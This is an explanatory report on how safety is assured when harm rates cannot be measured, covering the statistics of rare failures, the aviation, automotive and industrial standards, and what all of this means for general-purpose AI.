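# Process, hazard and capability assurance where harm rates cannot be measured

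## When can safety be shown by counting harms, and when not?

Safety engineers work to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from hurting people. They also need to give regulators and the public good grounds for believing that a system is safe. The most direct way is to run the system for long enough, record each harmful event, divide the number of events by the amount of use, and compare the resulting rate with a target. This report calls this method outcome-rate validation.

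Counting harms cannot show the safety of many of the systems that people most want to be safe. An airliner's flight-control software may fail so rarely that no practical test would detect a failure. A large language model has so many uses that it is hard to say what to count. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have therefore long relied on other kinds of argument for safety.

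*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains the standard engineering use of a few terms that recur in all of these fields. A hazard is a circumstance that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a crossing too fast to stop. A fault is a defect in a system, such as a wrong constant in the braking software. A fault may cause a failure, which is a departure from required behaviour, such as braking late. A fault can remain in the code for years before a particular combination of inputs causes a failure, and the failure may harm nobody, for example if the road is empty. Harm can also occur when every component meets its requirements, if the components interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its frequency, usually as their product. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence,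 that a system has a stated property in a stated context. If that property is safety, it is called a safety case.

### Counting crashes

Outcome-rate validation works for automated driving. Exposure is measured in miles, the event is a crash of a stated severity, and the baseline is the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, or about 3 crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58.

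These are the company's own numbers, though it publishes the data behind them. A partial outside check comes from the research institute of the US motor insurers, which studied 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). The reduction for crashes of all kinds was 68%, but in Austin the robotaxis did 4% worse.

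Even for road crashes, counting takes care. Waymo must report any contact that leads to damage or injury, while human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury figure upwards. It also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The choice of unit matters too. The United States has 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is. Analysts can resolve these problems because everyone roughly agrees on what counts as a crash or a mile.

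What the company still lacks, Clubic notes, is enough miles to treat fatal crashes separately. A little arithmetic shows why.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has run n times without a failure. Let p be the chance of failure on each run, and let the runs be independent. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so look for the value of p at which the luck required falls to 5%:

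(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if no failures occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The rule also applies to hours or miles instead of trials, provided failures occur at a constant rate.

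Under the rule, modest targets need relatively little testing. Three thousand trials without a failure support a claim of no more than one failure in a thousand. Road deaths are much rarer per mile, so bounding their rate takes far more evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. Even if Waymo's 271.3 million miles had included no fatal crash, the upper bound would be about 11 per billion miles, roughly the human rate. Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that the public will want self-driving cars to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Showing that by counting deaths would take about 30 billion miles without one.

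The rule also has conditions that are easy to overlook. The trials must be a random sample from the operational profile, the distribution of situations and inputs that the system encounters in real use. The tester must always be able to tell a correct outcome from a wrong one. And the future must resemble the past, which it may not after a software update.

### Three billion hours

Civil aviation has a clear event to count. Under *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". This is usually taken to mean a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this number to a target that aircraft systems should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100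 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

Showing that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, by the rule of three. One copy running continuously would need around 340,000 years, and a thousand copies would need around 340.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined possible ways around the long testing needed to measure very low failure rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for the first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They remarked that few projects can afford to test more than ten copies.

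One possible shortcut is to extrapolate. The failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and a reliability growth model projects that trend forward. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to published data on a program whose chance of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted an acceptable failure rate. The twenty-third bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years.

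Redundancy supports a very low estimate of the failure rate only if the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail on the same input only about three times in 10¹² executions. At one execution a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. An experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli discuss, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. Different programmers apparently make mistakes in the same places. A test that found no shared failures would not justify the low estimate either,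 since a century of testing could easily miss a rate of shared failure that is still much too high.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system took one input a month, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would be no faster than running them in real time.

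Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came at the problem through Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and works out how evidence should change it. Imagine an observer who begins with no view about a system's failure rate, so that every rate seems equally likely, and who then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for a further t hours without one is

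t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability of no failure is one half, so n failure-free hours, taken alone, support only about even odds of n more. This is consistent with the rule of three, because on the same assumptions the observer's probability that the failure rate exceeds 3/t₀ is e⁻³, again about 5%. Even after 3 billion failure-free hours, the odds in favor of another billion would be only three to one.

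An observer with other reasons for confidence can support a stronger claim than testing alone allows, and a limited test may then add something useful. But most of her confidence must come from those other reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand. The test changes the observer's belief so little that she can conclude the system meets the target only if she already gave it nearly even odds of lasting a million hours.

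A development method's track record is weak evidence that the next system built with it will be ultra-reliable. If the method has produced an ultra-reliable system on each of n earlier projects, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer who started out knowing nothing about the method. After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh system falls short. For most methods, nobody has good data on whether the first ten succeeded.

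How much reliability anyone can show for software depends on the system and the evidence. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though people sometimes cite their earlier work as if they had. Faster computers have raised the limit by making very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the check on its outputs are correct. Littlewood and Strigini still held to their main point, that some systems need more reliability than evidence gathered before operation can support.

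### What engineers do when they cannot count

The aviation industry's 1985 guidance for avionics software recommends good practice but sets no numerical target for software errors, because its drafters found no method of estimating them that deserved enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini criticized this approach, arguing that the industry demanded a very low failure probability, could not show that it had achieved one, and so adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification".

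That other method is one of three substitutes for a count. Process assurance is meant to justify confidence in a system by showing that its developers specified, built and checked it by prescribed methods. Hazard analysis is meant to show that a systematic search has found the circumstances in which the system could lead to harm, so that designers can remove or control them. An inability argument is meant to show that the system is safe because it lacks something it would need to cause the harm.

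### When nobody has said what to count

All of the difficulty so far comes from rarity. An aircraft's designers know what a flight hour is and what a catastrophic failure would be, so they could in principle measure the failure rate with enough money and a few hundred thousand years.

General-purpose AI means models, such as large language models, that people can use for many tasks the developer does not fix in advance. More testing time would not make it possible to count harms from these models, because the count lacks things it needs, such as a settled unit of exposure. The unit could be a message, a conversation, a completed task or a day of unattended work by an AI agent, and a day of such work may contain thousands of actions. The choice of unit could therefore change the harm rate by a factor of thousands, whereas the choice between counting crashes and counting crashed vehicles changed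 the crash rate by a factor of less than two.

It is equally unclear what event to count. A failure is a departure from required behaviour, and no one has specified how a model must behave in every use people will find for it. The same accurate answer about a lethal drug dose may help a nurse and endanger someone in despair. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when AI takes over work that needs human language and judgment, its failures can reach beyond physical injury to personal wellbeing, relationships and society at large. Police reports don't cover these wider harms, and some leave no mark that anyone could record.

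One way to make harms countable is to fix the task. A hospital could restrict a model to summarising discharge notes, define a harmful error and count how often one occurs. This is sound, but the resulting rate applies only to discharge notes, not to the model in general. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions", so a useful claim has to specify what it covers. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the reliability of even ordinary software varies from one user's site to another, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one.

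For the gravest harms that people fear from AI, rarity is a problem in addition to the missing definitions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks might require assurance at the level of 10⁻¹², a thousand times stricter than the aviation target, though they call the figure speculative.

This is why a substitute that works for aviation may not work for general-purpose AI. In aviation, the substitute replaces a measurement and can rely on existing definitions. Process assurance compares a program with its requirements, so those requirements must already exist. Hazard analysis starts from assumptions about the environment in which the system will operate, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe getting those assumptions right as often the hardest and most error-prone part of the work, even for conventional systems. An inability argument needs somewhat less. If a model cannot do something,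 it doesn't matter how often or in what setting people ask, so the argument needs no unit of exposure, though someone still has to specify what the model cannot do.

Aviation has the further advantage that its accident rate can eventually be measured. Airliners of a successful type make hundreds of millions of flights, and their accident record shows whether regulators were right to trust the methods used to certify them. Waymo uses its mileage in the same way. Before release, it argues in a safety case that its cars are safe enough, and afterwards it checks that argument against the crash figures. Without an agreed event to count and an agreed unit of use, a developer of general-purpose AI could run a model for years and still have no such figure for checking its argument for release.

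## How does assurance of the development process work?

Process assurance begins with engineers judging how much harm a failure could do. This judgement sets an assurance level, which specifies how rigorous development and checking must be. Each level has a list of objectives. The developer produces evidence that the work met each objective, and for the more important ones someone else has to check it.

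Three standards cover much of this practice. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies to electronic safety systems in general, and chemical plants and refineries use it heavily. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. DO-178C (2011), from the American industry body RTCA, covers airborne software and developed from the aviation industry's 1985 guidance.

### From severity to a level

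In aviation, engineers analyse the aircraft's functions before anyone writes code, and estimate what would happen if each function failed. Under the companion guideline ARP4754B, the severity of those failures determines the level, as LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing* explains. DO-178C has five levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
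| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

These counts come from Rapita Systems, a supplier of software-testing tools. Many other published tables give 30, 18, 5 and 2 in the last column for levels A to D. These are three fewer than Rapita's at every level, probably because Rapita includes the three objectives for dealing with the certification authority. Either way, level B has 13 more independent checks than level C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the FAA that reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C, lists the same 13.

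Level D mostly concerns the high-level requirements and whether the finished program meets them. Level C adds objectives for the program's architecture, detailed requirements and source code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires an independent check for 12 more. Holloway and Graydon classify every difference between Levels B and A as a matter of confidence, meaning that the software's job is the same but the regulator needs better grounds for believing the software does it.

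ISO 26262 has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest (the reverse of aviation's order). Engineers rate each hazard for severity, for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and for how easily the driver could keep control. Steering that locks at motorway speed gets the worst rating on all three, which makes it level D. Lowering any one rating by a step lowers the level by a step, until ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers do not consider how likely the steering software is to contain a fault when they rate the hazard.

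IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels, or SILs, from 1 to 4, and ties them to numbers. Suppose that pressure in a chemical reactor would rise dangerously about once in five years, and that the plant's owner can tolerate a rupture no more than once in 10,000 years. An automatic shutdown system then has to work on all but one demand in 2,000. That target, a probability of failure on demand of 0.0005, falls in the band for SIL 3. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the bands:

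| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Usually, nobody has measured how often SIL 3 software fails, so this table does not guarantee that it fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand.

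### Random and systematic faults

Valves corrode, solder joints crack, and manufacturing varies from one part to the next. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a manufacturer with records of thousands of valves can estimate how many will stick in a year. Engineers call such faults random hardware failures, and they are the failures that the calculation behind a SIL covers, according to the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

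The reactor's shutdown valve shows how the calculation goes. Suppose that it fails in a way that would stop it closing at a rate of λ per hour, and that nobody notices until the next test. If technicians test it every T hours, the chance that it has already failed climbs from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about

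λT / 2.

With a failure rate of one per million hours and a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and the result is 0.0044, nearly nine times the reactor's target. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.00037, which meets the target. Testing more often improves both the calculated and the actual safety of the system without changing the valve, because engineers find broken valves sooner.

A systematic fault is a mistake in a specification, design or program. Every copy of the system has it, and the system fails whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Testing the valve every month does not protect against a line of code that compares the pressure with the wrong limit. Adding a second controller that runs the same code does not help either, although adding a second valve would help a great deal if the first one stuck.

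People disagree about whether a failure rate is meaningful for software. Some statisticians argue that it is, because even if a program always fails on a certain input, nobody knows when that input will arrive. Daniels and Tudor reply that the usual models assume the same chance of success on every run, and that real programs violate this assumption. Their simplest example is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed the next day. They allow that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Many shutdown systems are roughly of that kind, so estimating a failure rate for them seems meaningful.

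The standards differ on this question. According to DO-178C, developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Daniels and Tudor note that IEC 61508, by contrast, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, and that an advisory annex tabulates how much failure-free use would qualify existing software for each SIL. At 95% confidence, SIL 4 needs 300,000 failure-free demands, or 3 billion failure-free hours for a system in continuous use. These figures come from applying the rule of three at the strict end of each band. A tester might be able to run 300,000 demands on a simulator, but 3 billion hours of testing is not feasible.

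So the standards require particular methods in place of the measurement. The software part of IEC 61508 has tables of techniques, such as code reviews and types of test, and generally recommends each technique more strongly at higher SILs. A developer who needs SIL 3 selects methods from the tables and justifies leaving out any that the standard highly recommends. ABB's *SIL Methodology Brochure* describes showing that a system meets its SIL as "far more than a quantitative exercise". Besides doing the failure calculation, the engineers have to satisfy rules on redundancy and show "systematic capability", which means adequate protection against design mistakes. ISO 26262 similarly sets a numerical target for random hardware failures, which is less than 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D, but specifies methods for software.

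For the valve, engineers therefore calculate the number in the SIL table from failure data, but for the program that decides when to close the valve, they use the number to look up the required methods. The table does not show whether programs built by the SIL 3 methods really fail less than once in a thousand demands.

### The evidence, and who checks it

Guidance from the European regulator EASA, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance but does not require it. A developer who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

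An objective states a result, for instance that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. DO-178C also describes activities for achieving it, but Holloway and Graydon point out that developers may propose others, so the activities are suggestions. This makes DO-178C less prescriptive than its reputation implies, and less so than IEC 61508, which has tables of named techniques.

The evidence is mostly documents. The contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows 22 kinds of record, including plans, requirements, source code, test procedures, test results and problem reports. Trace data link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that exercise it. With those links, a reviewer can start from any requirement and ask where it went, or start from any piece of code and ask who wanted it. (A trained neural network has no such links, because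 nobody wrote a requirement for each of its parts.)

Some of the objectives cover record-keeping. Developers have to label every version of every item, control changes, and be able to rebuild an old version of the program exactly. All the other evidence depends on unambiguous labels. Without them, Holloway and Graydon explain, nobody can tell whether a test result belongs to the program going into the aircraft or to last month's version.

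According to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*, independence in DO-178C means that the person who verifies an item did not produce it, so a colleague of the developer can qualify. The certification authority is further removed from the work and need not review all of it. The developer must submit at least a plan, a list identifying the exact software, and a summary of what was accomplished, and the authority can inspect the rest. IEC 61508 requires more independence at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). For the overall safety assessment, an independent person may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

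Authors tend to read what they meant to write, which is the argument for independent review. But a colleague who works from the same requirements can check only whether the program matches them. If a requirement is wrong, the author and reviewer can both wrongly conclude that the program is correct.

### Testing one decision

The best-known objective at level A concerns how thoroughly tests exercise the program's logic. The developer writes tests from the requirements, runs them, and measures which parts of the code they exercised. Any gap means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program contains code nobody asked for.

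The measure gets stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, the tests must also make every decision, a true-or-false expression on which the program branches, come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines this as showing, by running the program, that each condition in a decision (one of its smallest true-or-false parts) independently and correctly affects the decision's outcome.

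Take an invented and much simplified rule for ground spoilers, the panels that rise from an airliner's wings after touchdown to press it onto its wheels. The spoilers should deploy when the left or the right main wheels are bearing weight and the thrust levers are at idle. Call these three conditions A, B and C. The decision is

(A or B) and C.

Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage*, a page from a maker of testing tools, uses the same expression to show how little the weaker criteria require. Two tests, one with every condition true and one with every condition false, are enough to make each condition and the whole decision both true and false. But the code would also pass both tests if the programmer had mistakenly typed "A and B and C" or "A or B or C".

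Modified condition/decision coverage needs four tests:

| Test | A: left wheels bear weight | B: right wheels bear weight | C: levers at idle | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | yes |
| 2 | false | false | true | no |
| 3 | false | true | true | yes |
| 4 | true | false | false | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A independently affects it. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. The tests now catch both typing mistakes, because "A and B and C" would keep the spoilers down in test 1, and "A or B or C" would raise them in test 2.

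Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but the number doubles with each added condition, so a decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations. One more test than the number of conditions is often enough to meet the coverage criterion, so 20 conditions may need only 21 tests. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey thought the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

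The four tests omit the case where both sets of wheels are on the ground. Suppose the programmer had written the rule so that the spoilers deploy only when exactly one side bears weight. All four tests would pass with full coverage, but the spoilers would stay down on every normal landing. The coverage criterion doesn't require testing a normal landing, though a competent tester working from the requirements would surely try one and see the fault.

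*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes between what a piece of evidence measures and the useful claim that people derive from it. For example, tests can show that a program gave the expected outcome on certain inputs, and that those inputs exercised its logic to a stated degree. The useful claim might be that the program contains no unreachable code. To derive that claim from the test results, an engineer needs a theory of why such tests would reveal unreachable code.

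Even full coverage doesn't help if the requirement is wrong. Suppose the requirement had called for weight on both sets of wheels, so that "A and B and C" was the correct code. The tester would again write four tests, and in two of them only one side would bear weight. In those two, the spoilers would stay down, as required, and the tester would record a pass.

Something similar happened when an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993. Daniels and Tudor say one contributing factor was a requirement that the ground spoilers and thrust reversers deploy only when both main landing gear struts indicated weight on the wheels. The software implemented this requirement correctly, and deployment came late. It is hard to decide whether weight on one strut should be enough, because spoilers that rise too early are also dangerous. That decision requires knowledge of landings, crosswinds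 and wet runways, which the code does not contain.

### From a careful process to a low failure rate

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the inference behind this kind of assurance. Engineers examine a system's design and construction, become confident that it contains few or no faults, and predict from this that it will seldom fail. For airborne software, the inference consists of five claims, each of which depends on those above it.

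| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The developer met every objective for the level | Evidence: plans, reviews, test results and trace data |
| The software meets its requirements and has few faults | Judgement, informed by that evidence |
| The requirements are safe | Judgement, from a separate safety assessment |
| Software with few faults and safe requirements will seldom fail dangerously | Judgement about which faults remain and how often use will trigger them |
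| Dangerous failures will be rarer than the target, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Judgement: nobody has measured the rate |

DO-178C is a detailed standard, but it contains little explanation of why meeting its objectives should lead to software with few faults. When Holloway and Graydon tried to write down why each group of objectives was sufficient, they found mostly no reason in the standard or its supporting documents. In most places they could only record that satisfying the objectives is sufficient. Nor does the standard explain why level A has 71 objectives rather than 50 or 100. This doesn't show that the objectives are inadequate. Committees of experienced people wrote them, and their defenders can point to decades of service, although that is a different kind of evidence and needs its own scrutiny.

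DO-178C relies on work done outside the standard to ensure that the requirements are safe. Holloway and Graydon had to add an assumption to their reconstruction that a competent safety process had produced the requirements before the software team received them. Without it, the reconstruction would have seemed to equate correct software with safe software.

A system's failure rate depends on how often its operational profile triggers the remaining faults, not just on how many there are. One fault in code that runs ten times a second can bring a system down at once, while a hundred faults in a rarely used maintenance mode may never cause a failure. Since nobody has found the remaining faults, how often they will be triggered can only be estimated.

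DO-178C doesn't make the last claim, which is the one passengers care about. The figure of 10⁻⁹ that vendors' tables, including Rapita's, often print beside level A applies to the failure of an aircraft function, and the hardware behind that function has to meet it by calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest rough rates for the lower levels, around 10⁻⁶ for level C and 10⁻³ for level D, but call such allocations speculative.

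To claim a very low failure rate, engineers would need to be almost certain that a program has no dangerous faults. Suppose that, after all the reviews and tests, they are 95% sure it has none, and think that if it does have one, it will fail about once in 10,000 hours. The chance of a failure in the first hour of use is then 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or five in a million, which is 5,000 times the aviation target. To reach the target with the same assumption about faulty programs, the engineers would have to cut their doubt from 5% to 0.001%, and DO-178C does not include a method for quantifying that doubt.

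## Does a more rigorous process produce safer systems?

Bloomfield and Rushby believe that decades of airline flying show that careful development produces software that seldom fails dangerously. They write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step at which engineers check that a system's specification and program satisfy its safety requirements. They attribute the failures that did occur, such as the 737 MAX crashes, to requirements validation, where nobody noticed that the requirements left some hazard uncovered. Verification in aviation consists mostly of code reviews, testing and static analysis (examining a program without running it). Bloomfield and Rushby consider these methods elementary, slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to carry them out.

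Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, made a similar observation about the avionics standard that DO-178C replaced. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and no accident ascribed to software failure had destroyed one while it was carrying passengers. Daniels, writing before the 737 MAX crashes, called this result comforting and surprising.

Lesser incidents are more common, and specialists differ slightly on their causes. Drawing on a public compendium of computer-related airliner incidents, Daniels found that in most of them the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. He thinks "very few" incidents came from software that violated its requirements. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, goes further and says that essentially none came from programming errors. He relies on incident reports and anecdote because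 the companies do not publish their internal data. Nobody seems to have done a proper count. Australia's accident investigators looked for one for the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) and found no systematic evaluation of how often software design problems contribute to flight-control incidents.

A record without crashes also falls well short of showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby points to one accident with serious injuries and several incidents in which software played a part. That software had flown for far less than a billion hours, so he estimates that recent avionics software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. That rate is a hundred times the target for catastrophic failures, though none of these failures caused a crash.

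### Qantas flight 72

The accident that comes closest to contradicting Bloomfield and Rushby happened on 7 October 2008. A Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight-control computers abruptly pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

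The aircraft had three units that reported its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The computers compared all three values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single false reading. On flight 72, one unit sent bursts of false readings, or spikes, some of them 1.2 seconds apart. The algorithm could not handle that timing, and the computers reacted as if the wing were at a dangerously steep angle.

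Airbus developed revisions of this software to level A, but did not find the flaw in its peer reviews, safety assessment, simulations or tests. The maker of the sensor unit had not listed repeated, undetected spikes among the ways its product could fail. Airbus knew that spikes happened, but in its experience a flight had very few or none.

Whether flight 72 is an exception depends on what counts as verification. The program did what its designers had specified, so comparing the code with its requirements would have found nothing wrong. If verification means only that comparison, flight 72 is not an exception. But Bloomfield and Rushby's definition also includes checking the specification against the safety requirements, and that check seems to have failed, because Airbus had wrongly concluded that the algorithm could withstand any failure of a single sensor unit. The claim is probably still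 right about coding mistakes, which are mostly what DO-178C's objectives address.

The accident did not breach the certification limits. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours. That is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, and the limit for hazardous failures is 10⁻⁷. However, one event is too few to establish that the true rate is below the limit. The rule of three divides 3 by the number of hours when there have been no failures. With one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, slightly above the limit.

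A Boeing 777 had a comparable upset near Perth in 2005, after a failure in the same kind of sensor unit. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. The FAA later ordered all 777 operators to install upgraded software, according to Aviation Today (2010). The upgrade alone does not show whether the old software failed to meet its requirements or met requirements that were flawed.

### Comparing levels and methods

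The overall record has no control group. A better test would compare software developed with more and less rigour, but Daniels found almost no public data for this. Nobody had published the defect rate of level A software, or how it differs from the rate at lower levels.

The nearest evidence he cites is a 2003 article by Andy German, who reported on static analysis of the avionics software in the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport. Programs written in C had consistently high rates of anomalies. The best results came from SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada that makes programs easier to analyse, with one anomaly per 250 lines. German found no significant difference between level A and level B software.

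That result counts against the view that each extra level makes systems much safer, but it has several possible explanations. Under DO-178B, level A had 66 objectives and level B had 65. The extra objective was modified condition/decision coverage, and level A also required more independent checks. The comparison therefore tests only the effect of those additions, not of the 65 objectives that the two levels share. Level A programs may also do harder jobs, in which case equal anomaly rates could hide a real benefit. Daniels gives no sample size, so it is unclear how large a difference the analysis could have missed. Code anomalies are not always dangerous, and static analysis would not have caught a flaw like the one on flight 72, where the code matched a bad design.

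The gap between C and SPARK is more impressive, though a supplier who chooses an unusual language for its safety may also be more careful in other ways. Even at SPARK's rate, a program of 100,000 lines would contain 400 anomalies.

Evidence about coverage criteria is also weak. Daniel Jackson, who helped edit the National Research Council's report on dependable software, writes in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that studies have yet to substantiate the benefits of modified condition/decision coverage, which is extremely costly. Graydon and Holloway report in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that opinions about it differ and that little data is publicly available to settle the matter.

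An experiment on this would be harder to design than it sounds. Planting faults in a program and counting how many the tests find would miss two other possible benefits that Rushby points out. The tests may expose code that nobody asked for. They may also lead to more detailed requirements, because tests derived from the requirements can exercise every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code.

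Daniels proposes a direct trial. One team would verify existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. Another would verify the same software to level C, then do the additional work for level B and then level A, recording the defects found and the effort spent at each stage. This would at least show whether the later stages uncover any more defects. With only two teams, though, it would be hard to separate the effect of the level from the effect of each team's skill.

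In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) thinks it is not feasible to demonstrate a correlation between standards and accidents. He suggests the more modest question of whether a standard's higher levels reduce uncertainty about the software more than its lower levels do. Experts could begin by reviewing a standard's text and listing what could still be wrong with the software after a developer has met each level's requirements. McDermid speculates that some standards, possibly including the European standard for railway software, would fail even this test.

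### What else could explain the record

Aviation might have a good safety record even if the objectives in DO-178C contributed nothing to it, because so much else about aviation favours safety.

One reason is that, as Rushby notes, relatively few firms develop aircraft systems, and most of them have long experience and a culture of safety. Aircraft manufacturers have also traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. Several participants at a 2014 workshop organised by Graydon and Holloway thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards.

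Passenger aircraft also resemble one another, and their designs change slowly. Major innovations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, which leaves time to update the standards. Medical devices vary much more, and Rushby doubts that a single standard would work as well for them.

People and equipment can also stop a software failure from becoming a crash. The pilots of the 777 took over from the autopilot. Flight 72's crew landed safely at Learmonth. The aircraft's other two sensor units worked normally throughout, but the redundant sensors did not help because the computers used one flawed algorithm to choose between them. Daniels worries that the industry has depended on its pilots more than it realises, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

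Investigators and manufacturers also learn from what goes wrong. After flight 72, Airbus issued procedures for crews and redesigned the algorithm. By November 2009, 13 months after the accident, every Qantas A330 had interim software with better filtering, according to the ATSB. A fault that appears once in 28 million hours may therefore be fixed before it appears again. Such fixes keep the accident rate low even if the original development process was not especially good.

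Finally, software can make flying safer through what it does, regardless of how it was developed. Airbus told the investigators that its modern, more complex aircraft have fewer accidents than earlier generations. Part of that improvement must come from functions that older aircraft lacked. Rushby cites warning systems that compare an aircraft's position with the terrain ahead. They have largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

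Standards could also improve safety even if meeting their objectives reveals few defects. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a demanding standard may keep incompetent firms out of the market, or give a certifier the leverage to insist on a safer design. Either effect would lower the accident rate, but an experiment that measured how many defects each objective helps reveal would show little benefit.

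### Asking for evidence about the product

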